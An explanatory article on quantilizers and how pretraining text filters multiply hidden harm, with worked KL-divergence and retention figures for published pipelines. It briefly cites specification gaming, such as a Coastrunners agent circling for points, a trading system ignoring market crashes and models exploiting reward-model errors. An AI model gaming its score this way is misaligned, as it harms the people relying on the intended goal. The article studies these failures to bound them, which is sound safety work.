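# Counting a pretraining filter's retained fraction as a KL budget spent before quantilization

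## What is a quantilizer, and why would a text filter use up part of its safety margin?

A quantilizer is a procedure for limiting how hard an AI system optimizes. It ranks the actions that a trusted source might take by score, keeps the top few percent, and picks one of those at random, whereas an ordinary optimizer looks for the action with the highest score. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the idea in 2015 and presented it at an AAAI-16 workshop. Picking from the top tenth provably makes any harm the score leaves out at most ten times as large, on average, as it was in the trusted source.

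Developers of language models filter their training data in a very similar way. They rank web pages by a score, keep the top share, and train the model on what remains. If that model later serves as the trusted source for a quantilizer, selection has happened twice, and the factor of ten accounts for only one round.

### Why maximizing a score goes wrong

Problems can arise when a system optimizes a score that leaves something out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects some well-known cases. A learning system playing the racing game Coastrunners got its best score by travelling in a small circle and hitting the same boost instead of completing the race. Simulated creatures that evolved to move fast grew large legs and fell over. Those failures hurt nobody, but Taylor's abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper*, gives a more worrying example,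 in which a system is told to make money on the stock market and its objective ignores whether it causes a crash.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which maximizing a reasonably good score selects the worst option. A text generator answers a prompt with one of three outputs, which have probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, but the score also reflects a spurious feature and rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Score and acceptability rise together across ordinary draws, so checking typical outputs would not reveal the problem. Sampling from the generator as usual gives an average acceptability of 0.743, while a system that maximizes the score always returns the third output and gets 0.4.

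Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that this gets worse as the optimizer becomes more capable. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable maximizer of a fixed objective causes a catastrophe, unless the objective carries an impractically large amount of information about what its designer wants. Under the same conditions, simple or random behavior is safe, and optimizing with the right amount of restraint can do better than not optimizing. They restrain the optimizer with a penalty for straying from a safe reference distribution, whereas a quantilizer has a hard cap on how far it can stray.

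### Picking from the top fraction

A quantilizer selects from a *base distribution* of actions or texts whose expected cost someone has reason to believe is low. MIRI suggests using actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. For a fraction q between 0 and 1, a *q-quantilizer* ranks the actions by score, keeps the top q of the base distribution's probability, and draws from the actions it kept in proportion to their original probabilities. If the cutoff falls partway through an action's probability, only the part above the cutoff counts. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions with nonzero probability under the base distribution.

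In this invented example, a trading system can choose from ten actions. Action 1 is a manipulative scheme that earns the most and does great damage to the market. Action 9 is an ordinary blunder that earns little and hurts a bystander. The *hidden cost* of an action is the harm it does that the score does not measure, and it is never negative.

| Action | Base probability | Score | Hidden cost | Probability under a 0.2-quantilizer |
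|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 50 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 30 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 26 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The top 20% of the probability consists of actions 1, 2 and 3 (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.10). Dividing each of those by 0.2 gives the last column. The expected score is then 0.05 × 50 + 0.45 × 30 + 0.50 × 26 = 29, and the expected hidden cost is 0.05 × 100 = 5. The same arithmetic for other values of q gives this:

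| Strategy | Expected score | Expected hidden cost | Score minus cost | Ceiling on hidden cost (2 ÷ q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution (q = 1) | 17.2 | 2 | 15.2 | 2 |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 24.8 | 2 | 22.8 | 4 |
| 0.2-quantilizer | 29 | 5 | 24 | 10 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 32 | 10 | 22 | 20 |
| Maximizer (q = 0.01) | 50 | 100 | −50 | 200 |

The maximizer always runs the manipulative scheme. The quantilizers run it sometimes, but rarely, because it was rare to begin with. In this example q = 0.2 comes out best overall, which is a fact no designer could look up, since the hidden-cost column is exactly the one that designers cannot see. What they can know in advance is the ceiling in the last column. (The three-output generator responds well to the same treatment, incidentally: a 0.5-quantilizer returns the bad output 4% of the time and the best one 96% of the time, for an average acceptability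 of 0.88.)

### Where the ceiling comes from

Taylor's cost bound takes two steps. Write B(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer divides the probability of each action it keeps by q and sets the others to zero, and an action on the cut gets something in between. So no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier:

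Q(a) ≤ B(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

expected c under Q ≤ (expected c under B) / q

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Selection can multiply any action's probability by at most 1/q, so it can multiply expected hidden cost by at most 1/q as well. This worst-case factor is the *cost multiplier*. In the trading example, the 0.2-quantilizer's expected cost rose 2.5 times, although the bound allowed 5, because half of the base distribution's expected cost came from the blunder in action 9, which the cut removed. If all of the cost had come from action 1, it would have risen exactly fivefold.

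Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected score of any strategy that keeps expected hidden cost within 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the hidden cost turns out to be. As Carey restates the argument, all the hidden cost could sit on the action whose probability a strategy has raised by the largest factor, so the strategy can only guarantee an expected cost within that factor of the base distribution's. To meet the 1/q bound, a strategy therefore can't raise any action's probability by a factor of more than 1/q. Under that cap, the highest expected score comes from raising the highest-scoring actions to the cap and dropping the rest, which is what a q-quantilizer does.

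An action with zero probability under the base distribution is worse than any of these, since it could cause unlimited loss without changing the base distribution's average loss. Carey points out that a common compromise, choosing the single action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to human behavior, therefore fails to limit losses when the actions form a continuum, because every single action then has base probability zero.

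MIRI discusses the older idea of satisficing, in which a system stops at "good enough", and an obvious objection to it, which is that the system could reach its threshold by building a maximizer and handing over the job. A quantilizer will rarely do this if doing so is rare in the base distribution. MIRI also acknowledges that quantilization has weaknesses. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, perhaps because increases in probability multiply across choices. Ten choices in a row, each made by a 0.1-quantilizer, can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times more likely than it was under the base distribution. *Quantilization*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

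### What the proof takes for granted

The bound is a multiple of the base distribution's expected hidden cost, so it is useful only if that cost is low. With a multiplier of ten, an expected cost of 2 gives a ceiling of 20, which may be tolerable. If the expected cost is already ruinous, a ceiling ten times higher offers no reassurance. The proof doesn't establish that the base distribution is safe, so that requires outside evidence, such as the observation that people doing this kind of work seldom cause disasters.

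The proof also assumes that the hidden cost is never negative. Without this assumption, the second step fails, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. Carey worked out how much the result depends on this assumption. In his setup, performance is the sum of an explicit reward, which the system sees, and an implicit reward, which it does not. The base distribution is adequate to degree k if its average implicit reward is at least −k. When the implicit reward is never positive, this is Taylor's setting, and k is an upper limit on the base distribution's expected hidden cost.

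Suppose instead that hidden effects can also be good, up to some maximum m. The guarantee is then weaker, and the expected implicit reward may fall as low as −k/q − m(1 − q)/q. With k = 2 and q = 0.1, the floor is −20 when m is zero and −65 when m is 5. The floor drops because hidden benefits in the base distribution can offset hidden harms in the average, and a quantilizer may discard those benefits while keeping the harms.

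With no limit on the benefits or the harms, the guarantee disappears. Take two actions that the base distribution chooses equally often, one with a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other with a hidden harm of 1,000. The average is zero, which looks spotless. If the harmful action happens to score higher, a 0.5-quantilizer takes it every time and loses 1,000, and replacing 1,000 with a million changes nothing in the base distribution's average. Carey proves that in this setting exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. If the harms have a limit and the benefits do not, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure maximization, and a quantilizer in between does worse. (Carey also ran quantilizers in three simulated environments, with mixed results.)

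So Taylor's theorem suits tasks where outcomes can be much worse than the score suggests but not much better. It is debatable whether text is like that, since a web page can do unmeasured good as well as unmeasured harm. The bound covers the harm only if we count it separately and do not let the good cancel it.

### Measuring how far selection has moved

The cost multiplier records the largest change in any probability. Work on language models more often reports an average change, the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*. For a new distribution Q and an old one B,

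KL(Q‖B) = sum over all a of Q(a) × log( Q(a) / B(a) )

The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the new probabilities to the old ones, taken under the new distribution. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the *nat* when the logarithms are natural and the bit when they are base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the old distribution is a fair coin and the new one is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Heads is now 1.8 times as likely as before and tails 0.2 times as likely, so the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats, or about 0.53 bits. The log of the largest ratio, log 1.8, is 0.588 nats. It is higher because the divergence is an average of the log ratios and this is their maximum.

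The two measures are both Rényi divergences, and a forum post called *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* connects them to quantilizers. An agent that maximizes its score minus a penalty on the log of the largest ratio is a quantilizer. If the penalty is on KL divergence instead, the agent reweights actions smoothly, so an action's probability grows exponentially with its score and no action is eliminated. The two measures are equal for the 0.2-quantilizer in the trading example. Each of the three surviving actions is exactly five times likelier than before, so the average log ratio and the largest log ratio are both log 5, about 1.61 nats.

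### The same operation on web text

A language model that has learned to imitate human writing is a natural candidate for a base distribution, and developers already use it in roughly that role. Marklund and colleagues note that later training often includes a pull back toward the pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text. But developers can filter the human writing before they train that model on it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) describes filtering text from sources such as Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, as the standard approach, even though the paper's own experiments suggest that with enough computing power it is best not to filter at all.

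One widely used filter comes from *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), by Li, Fang and colleagues (2024). They trained fastText, a small, fast text classifier, to distinguish "good" documents from a random sample of web text. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains that the good documents were synthetic examples of an assistant following instructions and high-scoring answers from ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations. They did not come from encyclopedias or books. The classifier scores every web document for its resemblance to the good ones, and Li and colleagues kept the top 10%. This cutoff gave better models on their main benchmark average than keeping 15% or 20%. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a more recent model, describes a corpus that comes mostly from Common Crawl, with cleaning steps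 that essentially follow DCLM's.

A text filter that ranks documents by a score, keeps the top tenth, and draws from those is a 0.1-quantilizer over documents instead of actions. The score is the classifier's output, and the base distribution is the unfiltered text. The classifier measures how closely a document resembles a helpful explanation, not whether the explanation is true or what happens to people who follow it.

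Suppose one raw document in 10,000 gives confident, dangerous medical advice in the clear question-and-answer style that the classifier scores highly. If the filter keeps all of these documents and removes nine-tenths of everything else, their share rises to about one in 1,000. (If the advice were written in a rambling style, the filter would remove it and the share would fall.) A 0.1-quantilizer run on a model trained on the filtered text can then increase harm at most tenfold relative to that text. But if we trusted the base distribution because ordinary human writing is mostly harmless, that reason applies to the raw text. In this case, the filter has already used up part of the safety margin by multiplying the harm by ten before the quantilizer starts.

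## How much divergence does a filter spend, and when does that figure limit hidden cost?

A filter that keeps the top tenth of raw text can make one kind of harmful text up to ten times as common. KL divergence measures how far the filter moves the distribution on average. For the simplest filters, either figure can be calculated from the other, but in other cases they can differ enormously, and then only the maximum increase gives a reliable bound on harm.

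### The simplest case

Call the distribution of text before filtering the *raw distribution* P. A *hard filter* keeps every text in some set A and drops the rest. Its *retained fraction* q1 is the probability that a text drawn from P belongs to A. What remains is the *filtered distribution* P_A:

P_A(x) = P(x) / q1 if x is in A, and 0 otherwise

Dividing by q1 makes the probabilities add up to one again. Every kept text has become likelier by the same factor, 1/q1, and the KL divergence is the average log of that factor over the filtered text. The average of a constant is the constant:

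KL(P_A‖P) = sum over x in A of P_A(x) × log(1/q1) = log(1/q1)

A hard filter that keeps a fraction q1 of the raw text raises the probability of any text by at most a factor of 1/q1, so hidden cost can grow by at most the same factor. The filter's KL divergence is the logarithm of 1/q1. Keeping a tenth of the text uses log 10 of the KL budget, about 2.30 nats or 3.32 bits, and each halving of the retained fraction adds one bit.

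The formula doesn't include the classifier's score, so a filter that kept the worst-spelled tenth of the web would also have a divergence of 2.30 nats. The order of the two distributions matters because KL(P‖P_A) is infinite, since raw text includes documents to which the filtered distribution gives no probability. Every figure below is the divergence of the new distribution from the old one.

Log(1/q1) is also the smallest KL divergence from the original distribution that puts all the probability in A. A hard filter achieves this minimum because it keeps the relative proportions of the texts in A. Any other distribution confined to A changes those proportions and has a larger divergence, so developers who repeat their favorite documents after filtering will exceed log(1/q1).

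### When the cutoff splits a group

A quantilizer aims for exactly the top fraction q, but sometimes no set of outcomes has exactly that probability. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely and q = 0.25. The better outcome has probability 0.5, which more than fills the top quarter, so under the rule Carey writes out, the quantilizer always picks it. Its probability rises from 0.5 to 1, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula log(1/q) would give log 4, or 1.39 nats. An outcome on the cutoff still becomes at most 1/q times as likely, so the mismatch can only lower the divergence.

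One page at the cutoff makes no visible difference among billions of web pages, but a coarse score can put a great many pages there. Suppose a classifier gives whole-number marks, with 6% of the raw text getting the top mark and another 10% getting the next one. To keep exactly 10% of the raw text, the developer keeps all of the first group and a random four-tenths of the second. Text with the top mark becomes 10 times as common and text with the next mark 4 times as common. These make up 60% and 40% of the result, so the KL divergence is 0.6 × log 10 + 0.4 × log 4 = 1.94 nats, compared with log 10 = 2.30 nats if no pages were tied at the cutoff, while the cost multiplier is still 10.

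### Documents and what they do

Hidden cost depends on a text's effects, and many different texts have the same effects. The relevant divergence is therefore the divergence over effects, which is smaller than the divergence over documents, often by a lot.

Suppose that 20% of raw text consists of instructions. A filter keeps a quarter of the instructions and a sixteenth of everything else, which comes to 5% + 5% = 10% of the raw text. Over documents it spends the full 2.30 nats. But if all we ask of a text is whether it gives instructions, the change is only from 20% to 50%:

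0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.2) + 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.8) = 0.22 nats

The other 2.08 nats went into choosing which instructions to keep and which of the other texts to keep. The total always divides in this way, into a divergence between categories and an average divergence within them. Neither part can be negative, so sorting texts into categories can never raise the divergence. (Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.)

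The cost multiplier behaves similarly. Instructions became 2.5 times as common because the filter kept 25% of them and 10% of text overall. A category's share is multiplied by its own retention rate divided by the overall rate, q1. Since no retention rate exceeds 100%, no category's share can grow by more than a factor of 1/q1.

In an extreme case, a developer computes an arbitrary number, such as a checksum, from each document's characters and keeps the tenth of documents with the lowest numbers. This is a hard filter with q1 = 0.1, so its KL divergence over exact texts is log(1/q1) = 2.30 nats. Yet the surviving documents are about as accurate, rude and dangerous as the discarded ones, so the divergence on any of those traits is close to zero. Log(1/q1) is an upper bound on how far a filter has shifted such traits, but a poor estimate of the actual shift.

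### Filters that keep text by chance

A *soft filter* gives every text x a keep probability w(x) between 0 and 1. The retained fraction is now the average of w over the raw text, and the new distribution gives text x the probability w(x)P(x)/q1. Each text's probability has changed by a factor of w(x)/q1, so

KL = log(1/q1) + (average of log w over the kept text)

A probability is at most one, so its logarithm is at most zero, and the second term can only reduce the divergence. If w is the same for every text, the two terms cancel. For example, discarding nine in ten documents at random shrinks the corpus but doesn't change the distribution of texts it samples from.

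A developer flips the coin once per document, so the result is one particular subset of the crawl, just as with a hard filter. Relative to the literal list of crawled pages, even pure coin flipping would produce a divergence of log(1/q1). The formula above instead treats the crawl as a sample from a wider distribution of text, which is sensible because which of two similar pages was kept depended only on chance.

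OpenAI used a soft filter for its large language model GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to tell curated text, such as Wikipedia, books and WebText pages, from unfiltered Common Crawl. For each crawled document, they drew a random number from a Pareto distribution with shape parameter α = 9 and kept the document if the number was larger than one minus its classifier score. They wanted mostly high-scoring documents, but also some that looked unlike their curated examples.

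The keep probability follows from the random number generator that they name, a function in NumPy, the standard numerical library for the programming language Python. NumPy gives the density of its Pareto numbers as α/(1 + x)^(α+1) for x ≥ 0. The chance that a draw exceeds t is the area under that curve beyond t, which is (1 + t)^(−α). Setting t = 1 − s for a document with score s gives

w = (2 − s)^(−α)

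The filter always keeps a document that scores 1. With α = 9, it keeps on average 42% of documents that score 0.9, 2.6% of those that score 0.5, and one in 512 of those that score 0. It is easy to use the wrong Pareto distribution here. According to NumPy's documentation, its version starts at zero, while the classical one starts at a higher minimum, usually 1. With the classical version, nearly every draw would exceed 1 − s, so the filter would keep virtually everything.

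*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) rebuilt this filter with a different classifier, which separated Common Crawl from an open copy of WebText, and recorded the share of documents discarded at eight settings of α. Under the formula, a document with a score of zero survives with probability 2^(−α), so the filter must keep at least 50% of documents at α = 1 and at least 25% at α = 2. The rebuilt filter kept 59% and 36%, consistent with these bounds.

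The same figures are enough to estimate the soft filter's spend without the individual scores. The slope of log q1 with respect to α is the average of −log(2 − s) over the kept text. Multiplying that slope by α gives the average of log w, which the formula needs. For example, log q1 is −1.43 at α = 3. It falls from −1.01 at α = 2 to −1.79 at α = 4, a slope of −0.39. The average of log w at α = 3 is then 3 × −0.39 = −1.17, and the spend is 1.43 − 1.17 = 0.26 nats.

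The table does this for every setting. Calculating the slope at α = 8 also requires the retained fraction at α = 9, which was 6.02% according to *The Pile* (2021), the paper on an 800-gigabyte text collection whose makers used the same kind of filter.

| α | Share discarded | Retained fraction q1 | log(1/q1), in nats | Estimated spend, in nats | Cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.07% | 58.93% | 0.53 | 0.02 | 1.7 |
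| 2 | 63.51% | 36.49% | 1.01 | 0.11 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 76.10% | 23.90% | 1.43 | 0.26 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 83.29% | 16.71% | 1.79 | 0.48 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 87.61% | 12.39% | 2.09 | 0.74 | 8.1 |
| 6 | 90.26% | 9.74% | 2.33 | 1.02 | 10.3 |
| 7 | 91.98% | 8.02% | 2.52 | 1.29 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 93.15% | 6.85% | 2.68 | 1.53 | 14.6 |

*The Pile* uses α = 3 because that value gave the amount of text needed. This setting discards three-quarters of the documents but produces only as much divergence as a hard filter that keeps 77%, because much of the discarding is random and random discarding adds no divergence.

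The last column, however, shows how much more common top-scoring text becomes. A document with a score of 1 is always kept, so it becomes 1/q1 times as common, exactly as it would under a hard filter with the same retained fraction. At α = 8 the KL divergence is 1.53 nats. A hard filter with that divergence would make the text it keeps e^1.53, or 4.6, times as common, but the soft filter makes top-scoring text 14.6 times as common. If the harm is in that text, softening the filter reduces the KL divergence without reducing the harm.

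### How a small divergence can hide a large harm

The gap can be far wider than that. Suppose a disastrous kind of text has a raw probability of one in a billion, and some process raises it to 1% while scaling everything else down slightly. The divergence is

0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000000001) + 0.99 × log 0.99 = 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.15 nats

This divergence is less than the 0.37 nats between a fair coin and one that lands heads 90% of the time, but the disastrous text is now ten million times more likely. If each such text does a billion units of harm, expected hidden cost rises from 1 unit to 10 million.

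A hard filter that uses 0.15 nats of the KL budget keeps 86% of the raw text. It can't make anything more than 1.16 times as common as it was in the raw text, so if the expected cost was 1 unit before filtering, the filter can't raise it above 1.16 units.

The KL divergence doesn't reflect the difference because it weights each log ratio by how often the text now occurs, and the natural logarithm of ten million is only about 16. Initial rarity therefore gives little protection. If the raw probability were a billion times smaller, one in 10^18, the same 0.15 nats would be enough to raise it to about 0.4%.

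A KL divergence of d nats limits the cost multiplier to e^d only when the filter raises the probability of every surviving text by the same factor, as a hard filter does. Otherwise, the multiplier must be calculated from the selection rule. For a soft filter, it is the largest keep probability divided by q1, which is no harder to compute than the KL divergence and usually easier.

### What happens when harm has a heavy tail

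Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a whole class of distributions has the same problem as the one-in-a-billion example. They were studying reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, a second model trained to predict human ratings. Developers usually penalize KL divergence from the starting model, hoping this will keep the language model from exploiting the reward model's errors.

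Their theorem concerns heavy-tailed distributions, in which the chance of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If such a distribution has a finite average, some other distribution can meet any target for the average, however high, while staying within any KL allowance, however small. Kwa and colleagues were thinking of errors in a reward, but the theorem holds for any quantity, including hidden cost.

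Their proof moves a little probability to texts with very high hidden cost. Suppose the chance that a text's hidden cost exceeds t is 1/t³ for every t ≥ 1. The average cost is then 1.5. The chance of a cost above 1,000 is one in a billion, and the average cost of those texts is 1,500. Raising their total probability to 1% takes 0.15 nats of KL divergence, as before, and raises the overall average cost to about 16.5.

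Costs above a million have a raw probability of one in 10^18 and average 1.5 million. Raising their probability to just one in 100,000 lifts the average cost to about 16.5 again, but this time the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Texts that are a thousand times worse need a thousandth of the probability to raise the average by the same amount, while their extra rarity increases the divergence only logarithmically. The divergence needed therefore approaches zero as the costs become more extreme, and shifting more probability would reach any higher average in the same way. A cost multiplier of 1.16 would have held the average to 1.74 throughout.

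Limiting KL divergence works better when extreme harm is rarer than this. Kwa and colleagues proved that, for light-tailed distributions, a limit on the divergence also limits the average, which approaches its original value as the divergence goes to zero. For instance, if hidden cost is exponentially distributed with an average of 1, a divergence of 0.15 nats can raise that average to at most about 1.65.

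Kwa and colleagues found that the scores two open reward models gave to samples of text were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of these models scored as highly as possible. The best sequence they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and less than 0.03 points of reward. A single bizarre string is therefore an inefficient way to exploit a reward model. But these are measurements of scores, and harm from text may be distributed quite differently, since some real-world quantities, such as financial returns, are heavy-tailed, as Kwa and colleagues note.

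The theorem shows that a harmful distribution exists close to the original, but not that training would find it. Strictly speaking, no model with a limited context length can have a heavy tail, because it can read only a finite number of texts. Kwa and colleagues treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and looks heavy-tailed up to that point.

A cost multiplier doesn't make heavy tails harmless, because they make the raw distribution's expected cost hard to estimate. If texts that each do a billion units of harm have a total probability of one in a billion, they add one unit to the expected cost, but an auditor who read a million random documents would have a 99.9% chance of seeing none of them. The bound would still hold for the true expected cost, but the auditor would be applying the multiplier to a wrong estimate.

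In the same paper, Kwa and colleagues also analyzed hard filters, which keep only the outcomes that score above a threshold. In their model, a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail compared with quality, raising the threshold indefinitely returns average quality to its unfiltered level, because the highest scores are nearly all due to error. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without end. Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, but Gao's experiments offer some support, since models got worse once the filter became too strict. The cost bound holds in either case, because a hard filter with a given retained fraction has a multiplier of 1/q1 whatever the tails look like. The tails determine how much quality the developer gains by filtering.

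### Repeating the best text

A filter that either keeps or removes each text produces a KL divergence of at most log(1/q1). This limit no longer holds when developers include several copies of the documents they like best.

Suppose a developer has a pool of a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and needs 250 billion. A hard filter would take the top quarter, with a multiplier of 4 and a spend of 1.39 nats. The developer could instead take three copies of the top 5% and one copy of the next 10%, which also makes 250 billion tokens. The average text in the pool now appears 0.25 times. Text in the top 5% appears 3 times, so it is 3 / 0.25 = 12 times as common as before, and text in the next 10% is 4 times as common. Weighting each group by its share of the mix gives a spend of 0.6 × log 12 + 0.4 × log 4 = 2.05 nats. Only 15% of the pool is in the mix, and log(1/0.15)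 is 1.90, so the true spend is above the supposed maximum because the proportions among the kept texts also changed.

In general, a text's probability is multiplied by its repetition count divided by the average count across the pool. The largest such ratio is the cost multiplier. A hard filter is the special case with one copy of each kept text and an average count of q1.

*Olmo 3* describes web text chosen this way. The developers sorted the pool into 24 topics and ranked the documents in each topic by a quality score. They dropped the bottom 40% and let the number of copies rise with quality along a smooth curve, limiting the average count in any quality band to 7. In one plotted example, the top 5% reaches that limit. They fitted a separate curve to each topic to get the amount of text they wanted from it. In tests on small models, this worked better than flat filtering.

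The web pool held 8.14 trillion tokens and the final mix drew 4.51 trillion from it, so each pool token appeared about 0.554 times on average. Text that appeared 7 times was therefore 7 / 0.554, or about 12.6, times as common in the mix as in the pool. Some topics may not have reached the limit of 7, so 12.6 is an upper bound on the multiplier for the bands as a whole. A hard filter that supplied the same number of tokens would have kept one copy of the top 55% of the pool, for a multiplier of 1.8.

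Two retained fractions that could be taken from these figures are wrong because they leave out the copies, and both give multipliers far below 12.6. The curves dropped 40% of the pool and left 60%, which would give a multiplier of 1.7. The mix contains 3.15 billion distinct documents out of 9.67 billion, or about a third, which would give 3.1.

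## How much do real pretraining filters keep, and of what?

Four well-documented pipelines for turning web crawls into training text keep between about 1% and 9% of the crawled text. By the log(1/q1) formula, that is 2.4 to 4.4 nats, which means some kinds of text can become up to 11 to 79 times as common as they were in the crawl, depending on the pipeline. The range is wide partly because some developers filter more strictly, and partly because they count different things.

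### Retention figures in nats

Mohri and colleagues provide the most comparable figures because they applied several filters to the same text. They measured the share of tokens each filter kept in a random sample of about 670 million tokens from the DCLM pool, which contains text from Common Crawl pages gathered before 2023. Their English filter keeps documents that a fastText classifier scores as English. The repetition filter drops documents with too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases. The stop-word filter keeps documents that contain common English words such as "the" and "of" at least twice. A larger set of rules, which imitates an earlier dataset called RefinedWeb, combines these three filters with similar ones. The full DCLM-Baseline pipeline also removes duplicates and applies the classifier that favors helpful explanations.

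Li and colleagues ran that pipeline on the whole pool of 240 trillion tokens and kept 3.8 trillion. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues reduced 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes. *Olmo 3* started with 252.6 billion documents. Rules about spam, length, symbols, repetition and language left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates then left 9.7 billion.

Two other recent corpora have different starting points. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes how 111 trillion tokens of English and technical web text were reduced to 9.7 trillion, after an earlier step had removed exact copies. *GneissWeb* (Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) kept about 10 trillion of 15 trillion tokens, but it started from FineWeb, a dataset that other developers had already cleaned.

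| Filter or corpus | Source | Share of what | Retained fraction q1 | log(1/q1), in nats | 1/q1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English filter | Mohri and colleagues | Crawl tokens | 28.2% | 1.27 | 3.5 |
| Repetition filter | Mohri and colleagues | Crawl tokens | 45.3% | 0.79 | 2.2 |
| Stop-word filter | Mohri and colleagues | Crawl tokens | 50.4% | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| RefinedWeb rules | Mohri and colleagues | Crawl tokens | 13% | 2.04 | 7.7 |
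| DCLM-Baseline, small sample | Mohri and colleagues | Crawl tokens | 2.1% | 3.86 | 48 |
| DCLM-Baseline, whole pool | Li and colleagues | Crawl tokens | 1.6% | 4.15 | 63 |
| GPT-3's Common Crawl text | Brown and colleagues | Compressed bytes | 1.3% | 4.37 | 79 |
| Olmo 3's web pool | *Olmo 3* | Crawl documents | 3.8% | 3.26 | 26 |
| Beam's English and technical web text | *Beam Model Technical Report* | Tokens without exact copies | 8.8% | 2.43 | 11 |
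| GneissWeb | Gohari and colleagues | FineWeb tokens | 67% | 0.41 | 1.5 |

The first four rows describe hard filters, so their values in nats are the filters' KL. The other pipelines also remove duplicates, and GPT-3's filter kept documents partly by chance, so for them log(1/q1) is an upper limit on the KL.

The English filter alone accounts for 1.27 of DCLM-Baseline's 3.86 nats in the small sample. All the text in DCLM-Baseline passed this filter, so the pipeline keeps 2.1 / 28.2 = 7.4% of the English text. Measured against the English text, the pipeline uses 2.60 nats and can make a kind of English text at most 13 times as common, compared with 48 times when measured against the whole sample.

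### Why separate pass rates do not multiply

The English, repetition and stop-word filters keep 28.2%, 45.3% and 50.4% of the pool. At least 13% of the pool must pass all three, because the RefinedWeb rules, which include these three filters and others, keep 13%. Multiplying the three rates would underestimate this share at 6.4%.

These filters overlap, so multiplying their separate pass rates underestimates how much text they keep together. Multiplication would be correct if passing one filter made a document no more or less likely to pass another. But the stop-word filter looks for English words, so it mostly rejects documents that the English filter also rejects. At least 13 / 28.2 = 46% of the English text must pass both of the other filters, while multiplying their separate rates gives 23%. For the same reason, adding the three separate log(1/q1) figures gives 2.74 nats, although the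 combined filters use at most 2.04.

The error can also be in the opposite direction. If one filter keeps the longer half of all documents and another keeps the shorter half, no document passes both.

Pass rates multiply when each is a share of what the previous stage left. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives its figures in this form. Removing near-duplicates left 47.4% of the tokens, rules written for each subject area left 37.0% of those, and quality classifiers left 50.0% of the remainder. The product is 8.8%, or 0.75 + 0.99 + 0.69 = 2.43 nats.

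Running the stages in another order would change the individual percentages, but not the total if every stage judged each document by a fixed rule. A classifier that keeps the top 10% doesn't use one, because its cutoff depends on which documents are left when it runs.

### Tokens, documents and copies

A filter can keep quite different fractions of tokens and of documents. In Mohri and colleagues' sample, the RefinedWeb rules left 13% of the tokens, and the rest of the DCLM pipeline reduced that to 2.1%, or 16% of what remained. Li and colleagues set the pipeline's classifier to keep 10% of documents. If it also kept about a tenth of the documents in Mohri and colleagues' sample, those documents must have been at least 1.6 times as long as the average. The same step then uses 2.30 nats of the KL budget if counted by documents, or 1.82 if counted by tokens. The document figure suits a base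 distribution that draws whole documents, while the token figure suits one that draws passages, since longer documents supply more of them.

Duplicates complicate matters further. Suppose the raw distribution counts every copy of a text. Removing the extra copies then makes texts that had many copies rarer and texts that had only one more common. If a text had n copies, its probability changes by a factor of (average number of copies) / n. The KL divergence is therefore

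KL = log(average number of copies) − (average of log n over the distinct texts)

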